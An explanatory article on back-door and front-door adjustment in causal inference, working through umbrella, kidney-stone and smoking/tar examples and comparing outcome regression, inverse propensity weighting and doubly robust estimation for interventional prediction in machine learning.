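# Back-door and front-door adjustment for learning interventional predictors from observational training data

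## Predicting after observing and predicting after intervening

Back-door and front-door adjustment are two formulas from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of changing something. Both use data collected without an experiment to predict what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl presented them together in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995). Statisticians already used the back-door formula, which they called adjustment, and Pearl's paper gave a test for whether it applies, using a diagram of causes and effects. Machine-learning researchers have since taken up both formulas because supervised models, which learn to predict an output from recorded pairs of inputs and outputs, mostly learn from non-experimental data.

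Suppose a shopkeeper's diary covers 100 days, 50 of them rainy. The shopkeeper put up an umbrella outside the shop on 40 of the rainy days and 10 of the dry ones. Puddles formed on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days, whether or not the umbrella was up. Puddles therefore formed on 37 of the 50 umbrella days, so P(puddles | umbrella) is 0.74, while P(puddles | no umbrella) is 0.26. If the shopkeeper instead put the umbrella up every day, half the days would still be rainy and puddles would still form on 50 days in 100, so P(puddles | do(umbrella)) is 0.5, the same as if the shopkeeper never put it up.

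Both results average the same two rates, 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for dry weather, with different weights. Seeing the umbrella up makes rain 80% likely, so rain gets a weight of 0.8. Putting the umbrella up by decree carries no information about the weather, so rain keeps its ordinary weight of 0.5. If U is the only common cause of X and Y, as rain is here, and Y does not affect X, the two quantities are:

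P(y | x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u)

A model of the first quantity is an observational predictor, and a model of the second is an interventional predictor. Which one to use depends on the question. Someone who sees the umbrella and wants to know whether the street is wet needs 0.74, while someone who wants to know whether the street would be wet if umbrellas were banned needs 0.5.

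Ordinary training yields the observational predictor. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a model gives puddles the probability q on umbrella days, its average loss on those days is −0.74 log q − 0.26 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.74. Another ten thousand days of diary would make the estimate more precise, and a larger network could fit it more closely when there are many inputs, but neither would move it toward 0.5. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) states more generally that, with an unobserved common cause, a fitted model converges on P(y | x) regardless of the amount of data or the expressivity of the model. In Pearl's farming example, farmers decide which plots to fumigate against eelworms based partly on last year's eelworm population,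 which nobody measured. A comparison of yields on treated and untreated plots is therefore biased at any sample size.

This is because the same data can fit more than one causal story. Suppose there is a second shop where it never rains. The shopkeeper tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to put out the umbrella, which tips water from a leaking gutter onto the pavement, so puddles form on 74% of umbrella days and 26% of the others. A diary that lists only umbrellas and puddles would look the same for both shops. Yet P(puddles | do(umbrella)) is 0.5 at the first and 0.74 at the second, so no method that uses only the diary can give the right answer for both. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) uses this argument to claim that even a rich internal representation, if learned from observation alone, would not let a model answer questions about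 interventions.

A structural causal model specifies how every variable gets its value from its causes and from random noise. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved that causal models built from neural networks have enough capacity to reproduce all the distributions of any structural causal model, including the interventional ones. But training on observational data does not single out the networks that do so. Matching the observational distribution guarantees a match on the interventional one only for a set of causal models of measure zero, which means, roughly, that a model picked at random would never be in that set.

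*Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) extends a 2025 result by Robertson and colleagues about the uncertainty that remains as the data grow without limit. Uncertainty in a prediction under intervention comes from noise, from doubt about which class of observationally equivalent models is right, and from doubt about which model within that class is right. Observational data can identify the class but not the model within it. In the example, a longer diary would establish the values 0.74 and 0.26 but would not be enough to distinguish the two shops.

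The difference between the two kinds of prediction also appears in networks trained on simulated data. *DoTime* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic time series, compared pairs of networks of identical capacity, one trained with interventional data and the other with observational data only. On sample systems with back-door and front-door structures, the first network's predictions shifted toward the true interventional distribution, while the second's stayed on the observational one. The gap was larger for the back-door system. The experimenters could check the predictions directly against the true distribution because they had written the simulator, which is rarely possible with field data.

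When the training data contain interventions, learning to predict their effects is ordinary supervised learning, with the intervention as input and the outcome as target, as *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out. If the first shopkeeper had decided by coin toss every morning, the same network trained with the same loss would have converged to 0.5. The adjustment formulas matter when such experiments are expensive, unethical or no longer possible.

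### Causal graphs and the do-operator

To make an interventional prediction from recorded data, an analyst has to add assumptions about what causes what, usually in the form of a causal graph. An arrow from A to B means that A may directly affect B, with an effect of unknown size, possibly zero. No chain of arrows leads back to its own start. Most of the assumptions are in the arrows that the analyst leaves out, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, as Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics*. The first shop's graph is umbrella ← rain → puddles, and it differs from the second shop's in having no arrow from umbrella to puddles.

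Each variable in the graph gets its value from a function of its direct causes plus noise. The do-operator, written do(x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. In the graph, this means deleting all arrows into X. Under do(umbrella), the arrow from rain to umbrella is deleted but the arrow from rain to puddles remains, so nothing connects umbrella and puddles. This is only accurate if the intervention leaves the rest of the system working as before, which may not hold. For example, a ban on umbrellas might keep shoppers at home.

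A path is any sequence of connected arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Association travels along open paths but not along blocked ones, which some papers, such as *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026), call "closed". Whether a path is open depends on the variables between its endpoints and on which of them the analyst adjusts for (holds fixed while comparing cases).

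| Pattern | Middle variable | Without adjustment | After adjusting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | mediator | open | blocked |
| X ← U → Y | confounder | open | blocked |
| X → C ← Y | collider | blocked | open |

The collider differs from the other structures because selecting cases by a common effect can create an association between causes that have no influence on each other. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coins and a witness who reports that at least one of them came up tails. Before the report, knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict the other. After it, a head on the first coin makes a tail on the second certain, while a tail on the first leaves the second at 50%. Adjusting for a consequence of the collider can also create such an association.

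Back-door paths, which leave X through an arrow pointing into X, are the paths that carry confounding. Adjusting for more variables does not always block more of them. In one of Pearl's diagrams (with some intermediate variables omitted), Z lies on two back-door paths, X ← A → Z → Y and X ← A → Z ← B → Y. Adjusting for Z blocks the first path, where Z passes influence along, but opens the second, where Z is a collider. Adjusting for Z and A together blocks both.

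Statistics alone cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator. Both are associated with X and Y, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study. A causal graph often implies patterns that data can contradict. If rain is the only link between umbrellas and puddles, the two must be unrelated among rainy days and among dry days, and in the diary they are. But the same pattern would appear if umbrellas caused rain and rain caused puddles, so we need knowledge about weather to rule out that graph.

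### Identification, estimation and positivity

Getting from a causal graph to a numerical answer takes two separate steps, identification and estimation. Identification means showing that the observed distribution, together with the stated assumptions, determines the causal quantity. Formally, any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observed distribution must also give the same value for that quantity. The two shops fail this requirement as long as the diary lists only umbrellas and puddles. Estimation means computing an identified quantity from a finite sample, and machine learning methods can help with this step.

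If a causal effect is not identified, a better estimation method does not fix the problem. Pearl makes this point about the propensity score, the probability of receiving a treatment given the variables adjusted for. Propensity score methods compute the back-door formula efficiently, but they cannot be expected to remove bias if the analyst has chosen the wrong variables. The same is true of a neural network used for the same purpose.

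The back-door formula identifies the effect when the analyst has measured a set of variables Z, the adjustment set, that blocks every back-door path from X to Y and contains nothing that X affects:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The front-door formula covers some cases in which the confounder is out of reach. It needs a measured mediator M that carries the whole effect of X on Y, with no open back-door path from X to M, and with X blocking every back-door path from M to Y:

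P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x' P(y | x', m) P(x')

Both formulas average over combinations of values and require positivity, meaning that every such combination can occur in the data. For the back-door formula, each value x of interest must have a probability above zero at every value z that occurs. For the front-door formula, each value of M that x can produce must be possible alongside every value x' that occurs, so X must not completely determine the mediator M. Pearl's 1995 definition of identifiability includes this condition by considering only distributions that give every combination a positive probability.

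If the shopkeeper had never put the umbrella up on a dry day, the diary would contain no data for estimating one term in the back-door formula, P(puddles | umbrella, dry). A neural network would still return a number for that term by extrapolating from other inputs, and its output would not show that the number was a guess. Having only a few such days is also a problem. In the actual diary, half of the weight in the average for do(umbrella) falls on an estimate from ten dry days.

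### Predicting effects and predicting causes

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) introduced the terms causal prediction, for predicting an effect from its cause, and anticausal prediction, for predicting a cause from its effect. A doctor predicting what a drug will do for a patient is making a causal prediction, while a program that identifies a disease from a brain scan is making an anticausal one. The paper observes that anticausal prediction is widespread in machine learning. In its example, handwriting recognition, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so the label causes the input.

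The causal direction between image and label depends on how the label was produced. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would not have changed, so predicting it from a photograph of the skin is anticausal. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would have, so predicting the outline is causal. One photograph can have both kinds of label, since a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" is based on the picture. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

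Text has the same ambiguity. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) classes summarisation as causal, because the article came before the summary, and predicting a review's sentiment as anticausal, because the writer's opinion came before the text. Question answering can be either, depending on how the data were collected. For SQuAD, annotators wrote questions to fit an existing passage, while for Natural Questions, the search query came first and the answer followed.

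The word "interventional" has different meanings in the two tasks, and papers do not always specify which one applies. For a treatment X and an outcome Y, it describes the model's output, which should be P(y | do(x)). Applying this meaning literally to diagnosis would be useless, because editing a scan does not change whether the patient has the disease, so the probability of disease after an intervention on the scan is just the disease's base rate.

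What researchers mean in the diagnostic case is a property of the training data. Let X still be the cause, here the disease, and Y the effect, here the scan. Mao and Little (2025), in *Mechanism Learning*, whose letters run the other way round, resample the recorded data until they resemble draws from P(y | do(x)): scans as they would look if disease struck people regardless of age or of the hospital's imaging protocol. They then train an ordinary classifier to predict X from Y. By Bayes' rule such a classifier converges on

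P(y | do(x)) r(x) / Σ_x' P(y | do(x')) r(x')

where r(x) is the share of each disease class in the resampled data. That share is the designer's choice, and it matters. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the probability of a cause given its effect shifts whenever the cause becomes more or less common, even with no confounding at all. If a sign appears in 80% of ill and 10% of healthy patients, it implies an 89% chance of illness where half the patients are ill and a 47% chance where a tenth are.

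Removing the confounding can also reduce accuracy. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) gives the graph for brain scans, with disease as a cause of the image and a variable such as age as a confounder. Age alters the brain and also raises the risk of dementia, so an observational classifier can infer a patient's age from the scan and use it as evidence of disease. In a clinic with the same mix of patients, that evidence is sound, and discarding it can only lower the best achievable accuracy. The interventional classifier is useful where the link between age and disease differs from the one in the training data. Mao and Little built an artificial example from handwritten digits, in which images of a 6 tend to have brighter backgrounds than images of a 2. A classifier can score well on these images by measuring brightness,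 and testing it on data with the same pattern will not reveal that it does so.

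## Kidney stone treatments: the back-door formula worked through

A 1986 comparison of treatments for kidney stones has become a standard example of confounding. In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986), Charig, Webb and colleagues counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery (treatment A below) succeeded in 78% of patients. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), in which a surgeon removes the stones through a small incision in the skin, succeeded in 83% and cost about half as much. Splitting the patients by the size of their stones reverses the ranking:

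| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 273 of 350 (78.0%) |
| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B on both small and large stones, yet worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, attribute it to how doctors chose treatments. The doctors knew the size of the stones and tended to give the less invasive treatment B to patients with small ones, who were easier to cure. Large stones made up 75% of A's cases and only 23% of B's.

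To predict what would happen if every patient received the same treatment, we average each treatment's two success rates over the stone sizes of all 700 patients. Small stones account for 357 of them (51%) and large stones for 343 (49%):

P(success | do(A)) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

P(success | do(B)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

Adjustment turns B's 4.6-point lead into a 5.4-point lead for A. As in the umbrella example, only the weights have changed. The overall rates use the mix of stone sizes among each treatment's own patients, while the adjusted rates use the mix among all patients.

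We cannot tell from the counts alone that this adjustment is the right one. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) presents several causal graphs that an analyst could draw for this table. It chooses the one where stone size affects both treatment and recovery, because doctors considered size when deciding on surgery. Suppose the two columns had instead recorded whether the patient had a fever the day after the operation, which the treatment can influence. With the same counts and no confounders, the correct predictions would be the unadjusted 78% and 83%.

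### The back-door criterion and the derivation

A variable is a descendant of X if a chain of arrows leads from X to it. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012) restate Pearl's back-door criterion in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* as requiring that Z contain no descendant of X and block every back-door path from X to Y. In the kidney stone graph, arrows run from stone size to both treatment and success, and from treatment to success. Stone size meets the criterion because treatment cannot change the stones a patient arrived with, and the only back-door path runs through their size.

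The derivation starts by splitting the population under intervention by the value of Z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

This is ordinary probability theory, but it assumes consistency, meaning that "do(x)" refers to one definite intervention. Open surgery fits this assumption imperfectly because it covers more than one operation. *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention* (Loukas and Chung, 2023) lists the operations separately. For large stones, pyelolithotomy succeeded in 38 of 45 cases (84%), while a group labelled "nephrolithotomy/pyelolithotomy" succeeded in 154 of 218 (71%). The 83.3% figure is therefore a prediction for a hospital that uses the same mix of operations.

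Next, P(z) replaces P(z | do(x)):

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z)

The back-door formula can use the observed distribution of stone size, Z, because Z is not a descendant of the treatment, X. If the hospital sent everyone to open surgery, 51% of patients would still arrive with small stones.

Then P(y | x, z) replaces P(y | do(x), z), which gives the back-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

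This replacement depends on Z blocking every back-door path. Among patients with stones of the same size, the doctor's choice of treatment must be independent of how well a patient would do under either treatment. Statisticians call this conditional ignorability, and Shpitser and colleagues show that it is the weakest assumption under which adjustment works in structural causal models.

The replacement also requires the rest of the system to keep working as before. In this study, as Léon Bottou explains in *Confounding*, an essay on his website, success must depend on the patient's condition and the procedure in the same way even if the mix of patients or the selection policy changes. That dependence might change if switching everyone to open surgery left the surgeons overworked.

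Finally, P(y | x, z) must be defined for every stone size, which is the positivity requirement. The data meet it, since the smallest of the four combinations of treatment and stone size has 80 patients.

Even when the graph shows that a variable is the right one to adjust for, poor records of it can cause problems. Loukas and Chung leave out ureterolithotomy, an open operation for stones in the tube between kidney and bladder, because the original data don't record the confounder for it. Subtracting their counts from the usual table leaves 43 patients, presumably the ones who had this operation. The usual table counts all 43 as successes with small stones. Without them, A succeeded in 38 of 44 small-stone cases (86.4%), slightly less often than B (86.7%). The adjusted rates become 79.4% for A and 77.3% for B, so A leads by only 2.1 points, entirely because of its results on large stones.

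### Variables to leave out of the adjustment set

Adjusting for everything in the records can introduce bias, just as leaving out a confounder does. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024) point out in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* that adding a variable to a regression can pull the coefficient away from the effect it is meant to represent. Gultchin, Kusner and colleagues (2020) note in *Differentiable Causal Backdoor Discovery* that an estimate adjusted for the wrong variables can even be worse than an unadjusted one.

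Adjusting for a collider can bias the estimate, even if the collider precedes the treatment. In a hypothetical hospital, half the patients live nearby and half have an infection, independently of each other. Patients see a specialist before treatment if they live nearby or have an infection. Treatment A goes to three quarters of the patients who live nearby and one quarter of the rest. Infection lowers the success rate from 90% to 60%, and the choice of treatment makes no difference. Comparing the treatments without adjustment correctly gives a 75% success rate for both.

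Adjusting for the specialist visit biases the comparison, even though the visit comes before treatment and is associated with both treatment and outcome. Patients from far away see the specialist only if they have an infection, and most of them receive B. Among patients who saw the specialist, 80% of those on B have an infection, compared with 57% of those on A. With this adjustment, the back-door formula returns 77% for A and 72% for B, although the two treatments work equally well. Statisticians call this M-bias, after the shape of the graph. The web chapter *Controls* warns that matching methods are exposed to it because they typically include every variable observed before treatment.

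Adjusting for a descendant of X can hide a real effect. Suppose that A works better than B only because it leaves fewer stone fragments the day after the operation, and let Z be the amount of fragments. Patients with equal amounts of fragments then do equally well whichever treatment they had, so P(y | x, z) is the same for A and B. Averaging over P(z) therefore gives both treatments the same success rate, even though A is better. Adjusting for a consequence of the fragments, such as pain a week later, would usually distort the estimate too.

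Adjusting for a descendant of X does not always bias the estimate. Shpitser and colleagues describe a drug study in which nobody knows whether long-term alcohol abuse began before or after patients took the drug. If it began before, it damaged the liver and affected both the reaction to the drug and the outcome, so the analyst should adjust for it. If it began after, it had no time to affect the outcome, and adjusting for it changes nothing. Adjusting therefore gives the right answer either way, although it violates the back-door criterion in the second case.

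Shpitser and colleagues therefore replace the back-door criterion with a complete one, which accepts every set that works and rejects every set that can fail. It has two rules:

- Z may not contain any variable that lies on a causal path from X to Y after X itself, or any descendant of such a variable. A causal path is one on which all arrows point from X toward Y.
- Z must block every other path between X and Y.

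The second rule covers more than back-door paths. Suppose the treatment and a patient's general health both affect whether the patient returns to the clinic within a month, and general health also affects success. The path treatment → return visit ← health → success starts with an arrow out of the treatment, so it is not a back-door path. It is blocked unless we adjust for the return visit. Shpitser and colleagues prove that if an adjustment set breaks either rule, the formula gives the wrong answer for some causal model with the same graph.

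### Three ways to estimate the formula

The formula takes a few lines of arithmetic when there is one binary confounder. But with dozens of measured variables, most combinations of values occur once or never in the data, so an analyst has to fit a model that pools information across similar patients. The analyst can model two things, the outcome and the choice of treatment.

In outcome regression, the analyst uses ordinary supervised training to fit a model f(x, z) that estimates P(y | x, z), the probability of success given treatment and stone size. The causal step is to set the treatment input to A for all 700 patients, including the 350 who received B, and average the predictions. This gives an estimate of 83.3% for P(success | do(A)). Averaging only over the patients who received A would give 78% again, because their stone sizes follow P(z | x) rather than P(z).

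The accuracy of the estimate depends on the fitted model. A logistic regression with one term for treatment and one for stone size forces the odds ratio between the treatments to be the same for small and large stones, but in the table it is 2.1 for small stones and 1.2 for large ones. Fitted to these data, the regression gives success rates of 82.5% for A and 77.1% for B. The error is under one percentage point here, but more patients would not reduce it. Loukas and Chung show the effect of the same restriction in tuberculosis records from 1910. The odds ratio for dying in Richmond relative to New York was 0.59 for African Americans and 0.90 for white residents, and the logistic model gave 0.73 for both.

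**Inverse propensity weighting.** This method models the doctor's choice and needs no model of the outcome. Without an intervention, the joint probability of a patient's record is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). The do-operator deletes the factor P(x | z), as the definition in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* makes explicit. Dividing each record by the probability of the treatment that the patient received does the same thing to the data:

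| Group | Patients | Probability of this treatment given stone size | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 87 | 0.244 | 4.10 | 357 | 332.4 |
| A, large | 263 | 0.767 | 1.30 | 343 | 250.4 |
| B, small | 270 | 0.756 | 1.32 | 357 | 309.4 |
| B, large | 80 | 0.233 | 4.29 | 343 | 235.8 |

After weighting, each treatment group has 357 small-stone and 343 large-stone patients, as if all 700 had received that treatment. The weighted successes total 582.8 of 700 for A (83.3%) and 545.2 of 700 for B (77.9%). The same weights can be used in the training loss of a classifier.

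The propensity score condenses all of Z into one number. Gultchin and colleagues draw it as an extra node in the graph that blocks every back-door path by itself. The drawback of weighting is that a single unusual outcome can move the estimate, because a patient who had a 1% chance of the treatment they received counts as 100 patients. Patients with such unlikely treatments become more common as the number of covariates grows.

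**Doubly robust estimation.** The third method starts from the outcome model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them. Let e(x | z) be the estimated probability of treatment x given z. For each treatment x, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ_i [ f(x, z_i) + 1(x_i = x) (y_i − f(x, z_i)) / e(x | z_i) ]

where 1(x_i = x) equals 1 for patients who received x and 0 for the others. The second term takes the prediction errors on the patients who received x and scales them up to the whole population.

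Suppose the outcome model ignores stone size and predicts 78% for every patient on A. It then expects 67.9 successes among the 87 small-stone patients, 13.1 fewer than there were, and overestimates the large-stone successes by the same 13.1. Without weights, these errors would cancel. With weights of 4.10 and 1.30 they add up to 36.8 extra successes per 700 patients, or 5.3 points, which raises the estimate from 78.0% to 83.3%. If only the propensity model ignores stone size, the outcome model's errors average to zero within each group and there is nothing to correct:

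| Outcome model | Propensity model | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses stone size | uses stone size | 83.3% | 77.9% |
| ignores stone size | uses stone size | 83.3% | 77.9% |
| uses stone size | ignores stone size | 83.3% | 77.9% |
| ignores stone size | ignores stone size | 78.0% | 82.6% |

The estimator is "doubly robust" because, in a large sample, it is correct if either model is. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents it as a way to reduce both the variance of weighting and the bias of outcome regression. But it protects only against mistakes in fitting the models. If nobody had recorded stone size, both models would lack the same confounder, and the method would return the result in the last row of the table. It also doesn't help if Z includes a collider that opens a path, or if some kinds of patients never receive one of the treatments.

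The adjusted estimate also has sampling error. A standard 95% confidence interval for A's adjusted lead, calculated from the four groups, runs from about −1 to +12 percentage points. So even if stone size is the only confounder, 700 patients are too few to establish that A works better. More than half of the estimate's variance comes from the 80 patients with large stones who received B.

### Confounders that nobody measured

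Bottou and colleagues write that the real problem is the confounders we do not know about. Bottou's essay suggests the availability of an experienced surgeon as a possible example in the kidney stone study, since it could affect both the choice of treatment and the result.

Differences in surgeons' experience could account for the entire difference in success rates between the treatments. Suppose that experienced surgeons cure 95% of small stones and 80% of large ones, that other surgeons cure 80% and 60%, and that the two treatments are equally good. If experienced surgeons handled 87% of A's small-stone cases, 65% of A's large-stone cases and 44% of B's cases for each stone size, they would produce the success rates in the table. The same records could therefore arise whether A is better or the treatments are equally good, as in the example of the two umbrella shops.

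Worst-case bounds, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* associates with the economist Charles Manski, show how little the data establish without assumptions. We know how A worked only for the 350 patients who received it. If it would have failed for all the others, its success rate across all 700 would be 39%, and if it would have cured all of them, 89%. The corresponding range for B is 41% to 91%. The difference could therefore lie anywhere from 52 points in favour of B to 48 points in favour of A.

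Randomisation solves the problem because a coin toss is unrelated to the surgeon's experience or to anything about the patient. Without randomisation, an implausible answer can sometimes reveal that an adjustment has failed. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect of mechanical ventilation on deaths in three intensive-care databases, adjusting for age, sex, physiological signals and a standard severity score. In all three, ventilation appeared to increase mortality among the patients who received it. Specialists would strongly reject that conclusion, so the paper treats the result as a near-certain sign of unobserved confounding. It also states that data alone can rarely rule out such confounding.

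Plečko and colleagues propose finding the missing variables by questioning the people who made the decisions. Whatever influenced a doctor's choice must have been available to the doctor at the time. Researchers would show the doctor pairs of patients, one treated and one untreated, and ask why the decisions differed. The two patients might have identical records, or the treated one might look less ill on every recorded measure, so the records cannot explain the choice.

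The supporting theorems assume that greater hidden severity never makes treatment less likely and that, among patients with the same records, different kinds of hidden severity tend to occur together. The evidence so far comes from partly simulated data, in which clinical notes stand in for the doctors' knowledge. Interviews of this kind could reveal a confounder such as surgeon experience, but finding none would not prove that none exists.

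Other proposals look for signs of confounding in the data. According to Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unobserved Confounders*, earlier methods either assume linear relationships or need data from several environments with different causal mechanisms. Their test needs neither. It fits the outcome twice using flexible regression, the second time giving more weight to records with large input values. According to their theorem, the two fits agree in unlimited data if and only if there is no unobserved confounder. The theorem assumes that the confounder and the noise each add a separate term to the treatment and to the outcome. In experiments on synthetic data and a dataset of twins, the test detected confounding better than existing methods.

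The result also depends on how flexible the regression model is. A model that can represent any function of treatment and covariates converges on the average outcome for each combination of inputs under either weighting, whether or not a confounder exists. In the kidney stone data, such a model would return the same four success rates both times, so the test would show nothing even if surgeon experience explained the whole difference. A model too simple for the data could produce two different fits even without confounding.

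Gultchin and colleagues build on a check that uses an auxiliary variable W, which influences the treatment and has no other open path to the outcome. The surgical rota might serve as W if it affects which operation a patient gets and nothing else relevant to the outcome. Treatment is then a collider between the rota and any hidden confounder, so adjusting for treatment opens a path from the rota through the confounder to the outcome. If the rota helps to predict success given Z alone, but not given both Z and the treatment, then Z is a valid adjustment set.

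This conclusion requires that W and Z precede the treatment and the outcome, and that no two paths cancel exactly. Gultchin and colleagues assume that a suitable W exists and search for a suitable Z by gradient descent. Their implementation uses linear models. The assumption about W is partly testable, because without a suitable W the search should fail to remove the remaining association. The rota would fail this test if it also determined how experienced the surgeon was.

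## Smoking, tar and cancer: the front-door formula worked through

When nobody recorded the confounder, as with surgeons' experience in the kidney stone study, the back-door formula is no help, but the front-door formula sometimes works because it uses a measured variable through which the treatment acts. Pearl's usual example is smoking and lung cancer. Khamseh, in *Methods for Causal Inference*, recounts how the tobacco industry argued around 1970 that a genotype might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine, which would explain the correlation between smoking and cancer. Nobody had measured such a genotype, but if smoking causes cancer by leaving tar in the lungs, measurements of tar may be enough to estimate the effect of smoking.

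Pearl invented records for 800 people, half of them smokers. The table gives the number who developed cancer:

| | Tar | No tar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 57 of 380 (15%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 59 of 400 (14.75%) |
| Non-smokers | 19 of 20 (95%) | 342 of 380 (90%) | 361 of 400 (90.25%) |

The rates are deliberately absurd, and they support two opposite arguments. The tobacco industry could point out that smokers get far less cancer than non-smokers, both overall and among people with the same tar status. An anti-smoking campaigner could reply that 95% of smokers have tar, compared with 5% of non-smokers, and that in both groups the cancer rate is 5 percentage points higher among people with tar. The front-door formula supports the campaigner, provided three conditions hold.

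### The three conditions and the derivation

In Pearl's graph, smoking (X) affects tar (M), tar affects cancer (Y), and an unmeasured genotype (U) affects smoking and cancer. The three conditions of the front-door criterion then mean that:

- Smoking causes cancer only by way of tar, which intercepts every directed path from X to Y.
- Smoking and tar have no common cause.
- Among people with the same smoking status, tar and cancer are associated only because tar causes cancer.

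The formula then follows from two back-door adjustments in a row, one for the effect of smoking on tar and one for the effect of tar on cancer.

For the effect of smoking on tar, the only back-door path is X ← U → Y ← M. Cancer is a collider on this path and blocks it, so there is nothing to adjust for:

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)

If everyone smoked, 95% would have tar, and if nobody did, 5% would.

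For the effect of tar on cancer, the back-door path is M ← X ← U → Y. Adjusting for smoking blocks it, even though the genotype remains unknown:

P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x' P(y | x', m) P(x')

Half of the people smoke, so the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 95% = 55% if everyone had tar and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50% if nobody did. Without the adjustment, tar would seem to protect people, since 19% of those with tar have cancer, compared with 86% of those without.

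Joining the two results takes one more step. Once someone sets X from outside, the genotype no longer influences smoking, so nothing confounds tar and cancer, and observing a level of tar is as informative as setting it. Because smoking acts only through tar, it also makes no further difference once tar is set. So P(y | do(x), m) equals P(y | do(m)), and averaging over tar gives the front-door formula:

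P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x' P(y | x', m) P(x')

P(cancer | do(smoking)) = 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.5475

P(cancer | do(no smoking)) = 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.5025

In the raw data, the cancer rate is 75.5 percentage points lower among smokers than among non-smokers. According to the front-door formula, smoking raises the cancer rate by 4.5 points. This is the product of smoking's effect on tar (90 points) and tar's effect on cancer (5 points), or 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045.

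One objection to this derivation is that it sets tar to chosen values, and it is unclear what it would mean to do that to someone's lungs. Bartels (2026), in *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions*, derives the same formula without intervening on tar. The derivation uses a graph that separates the value of X a person would have chosen, x', from the value the intervention imposes, x. This separation also explains why the formula contains both.

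Suppose that all 800 people are made to smoke. Of the 400 who would have smoked anyway, 59 get cancer, as before. Of the 400 who would not have smoked, 380 now have tar. The choice they would have made still gives the same information about their genotype, and the imposed smoking affects cancer only through tar. Those 380 therefore get cancer at the rate recorded for non-smokers with tar, 95%, which gives 361 cases. The other 20 have no tar and get cancer at a rate of 90%, which adds 18 cases. The total is 438 of 800, or 54.75%. If nobody is allowed to smoke, the same reasoning gives 402 of 800, or 50.25%.

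We can check the result by inventing a genotype that would produce these records. Suppose every smoker and no non-smoker has it, and it lowers the risk of cancer by 80 percentage points, with or without tar. If everyone smoked, 14.75% of carriers and 94.75% of non-carriers would get cancer, an average of 54.75%. This genotype makes people smoke, as the industry proposed, but it protects them from cancer instead of causing it. Back-door adjustment would be impossible even if the genotype were measured, because the records would contain no carriers who do not smoke and no non-carriers who do.

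Even if all three conditions hold, 800 people are too few to establish that smoking is harmful here. The estimate of tar's effect depends on the 20 smokers without tar and the 20 non-smokers with it. A standard 95% confidence interval for the effect of smoking runs from about −3 to +12 points, and two more cancers among the smokers without tar would have reduced the estimate to zero.

### Breaking the conditions one at a time

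Other causal stories could have produced exactly the same 800 records. The formula would return the same two numbers for each of them, but the true effects would differ:

| How the records came about | Cancer if everyone smokes | Cancer if nobody smokes |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 54.75% | 50.25% |
| Smoking also prevents cancer directly, and there is no hidden genotype | 14.75% | 90.25% |
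| The genotype causes both smoking and tar, and smoking leaves no tar | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Dusty workplaces cause tar and cancer, and tar is harmless | 52.5% | 52.5% |

Among people with the same tar status, the cancer rate is 80 percentage points lower in smokers than in non-smokers. The front-door formula assumes that smoking affects cancer only through tar, so it attributes this whole difference to the hidden genotype. If there is no hidden genotype and the difference is a direct effect of smoking, the raw rates are the correct predictions. The formula then captures only the part of the effect that passes through tar, which here has the opposite sign to the total effect.

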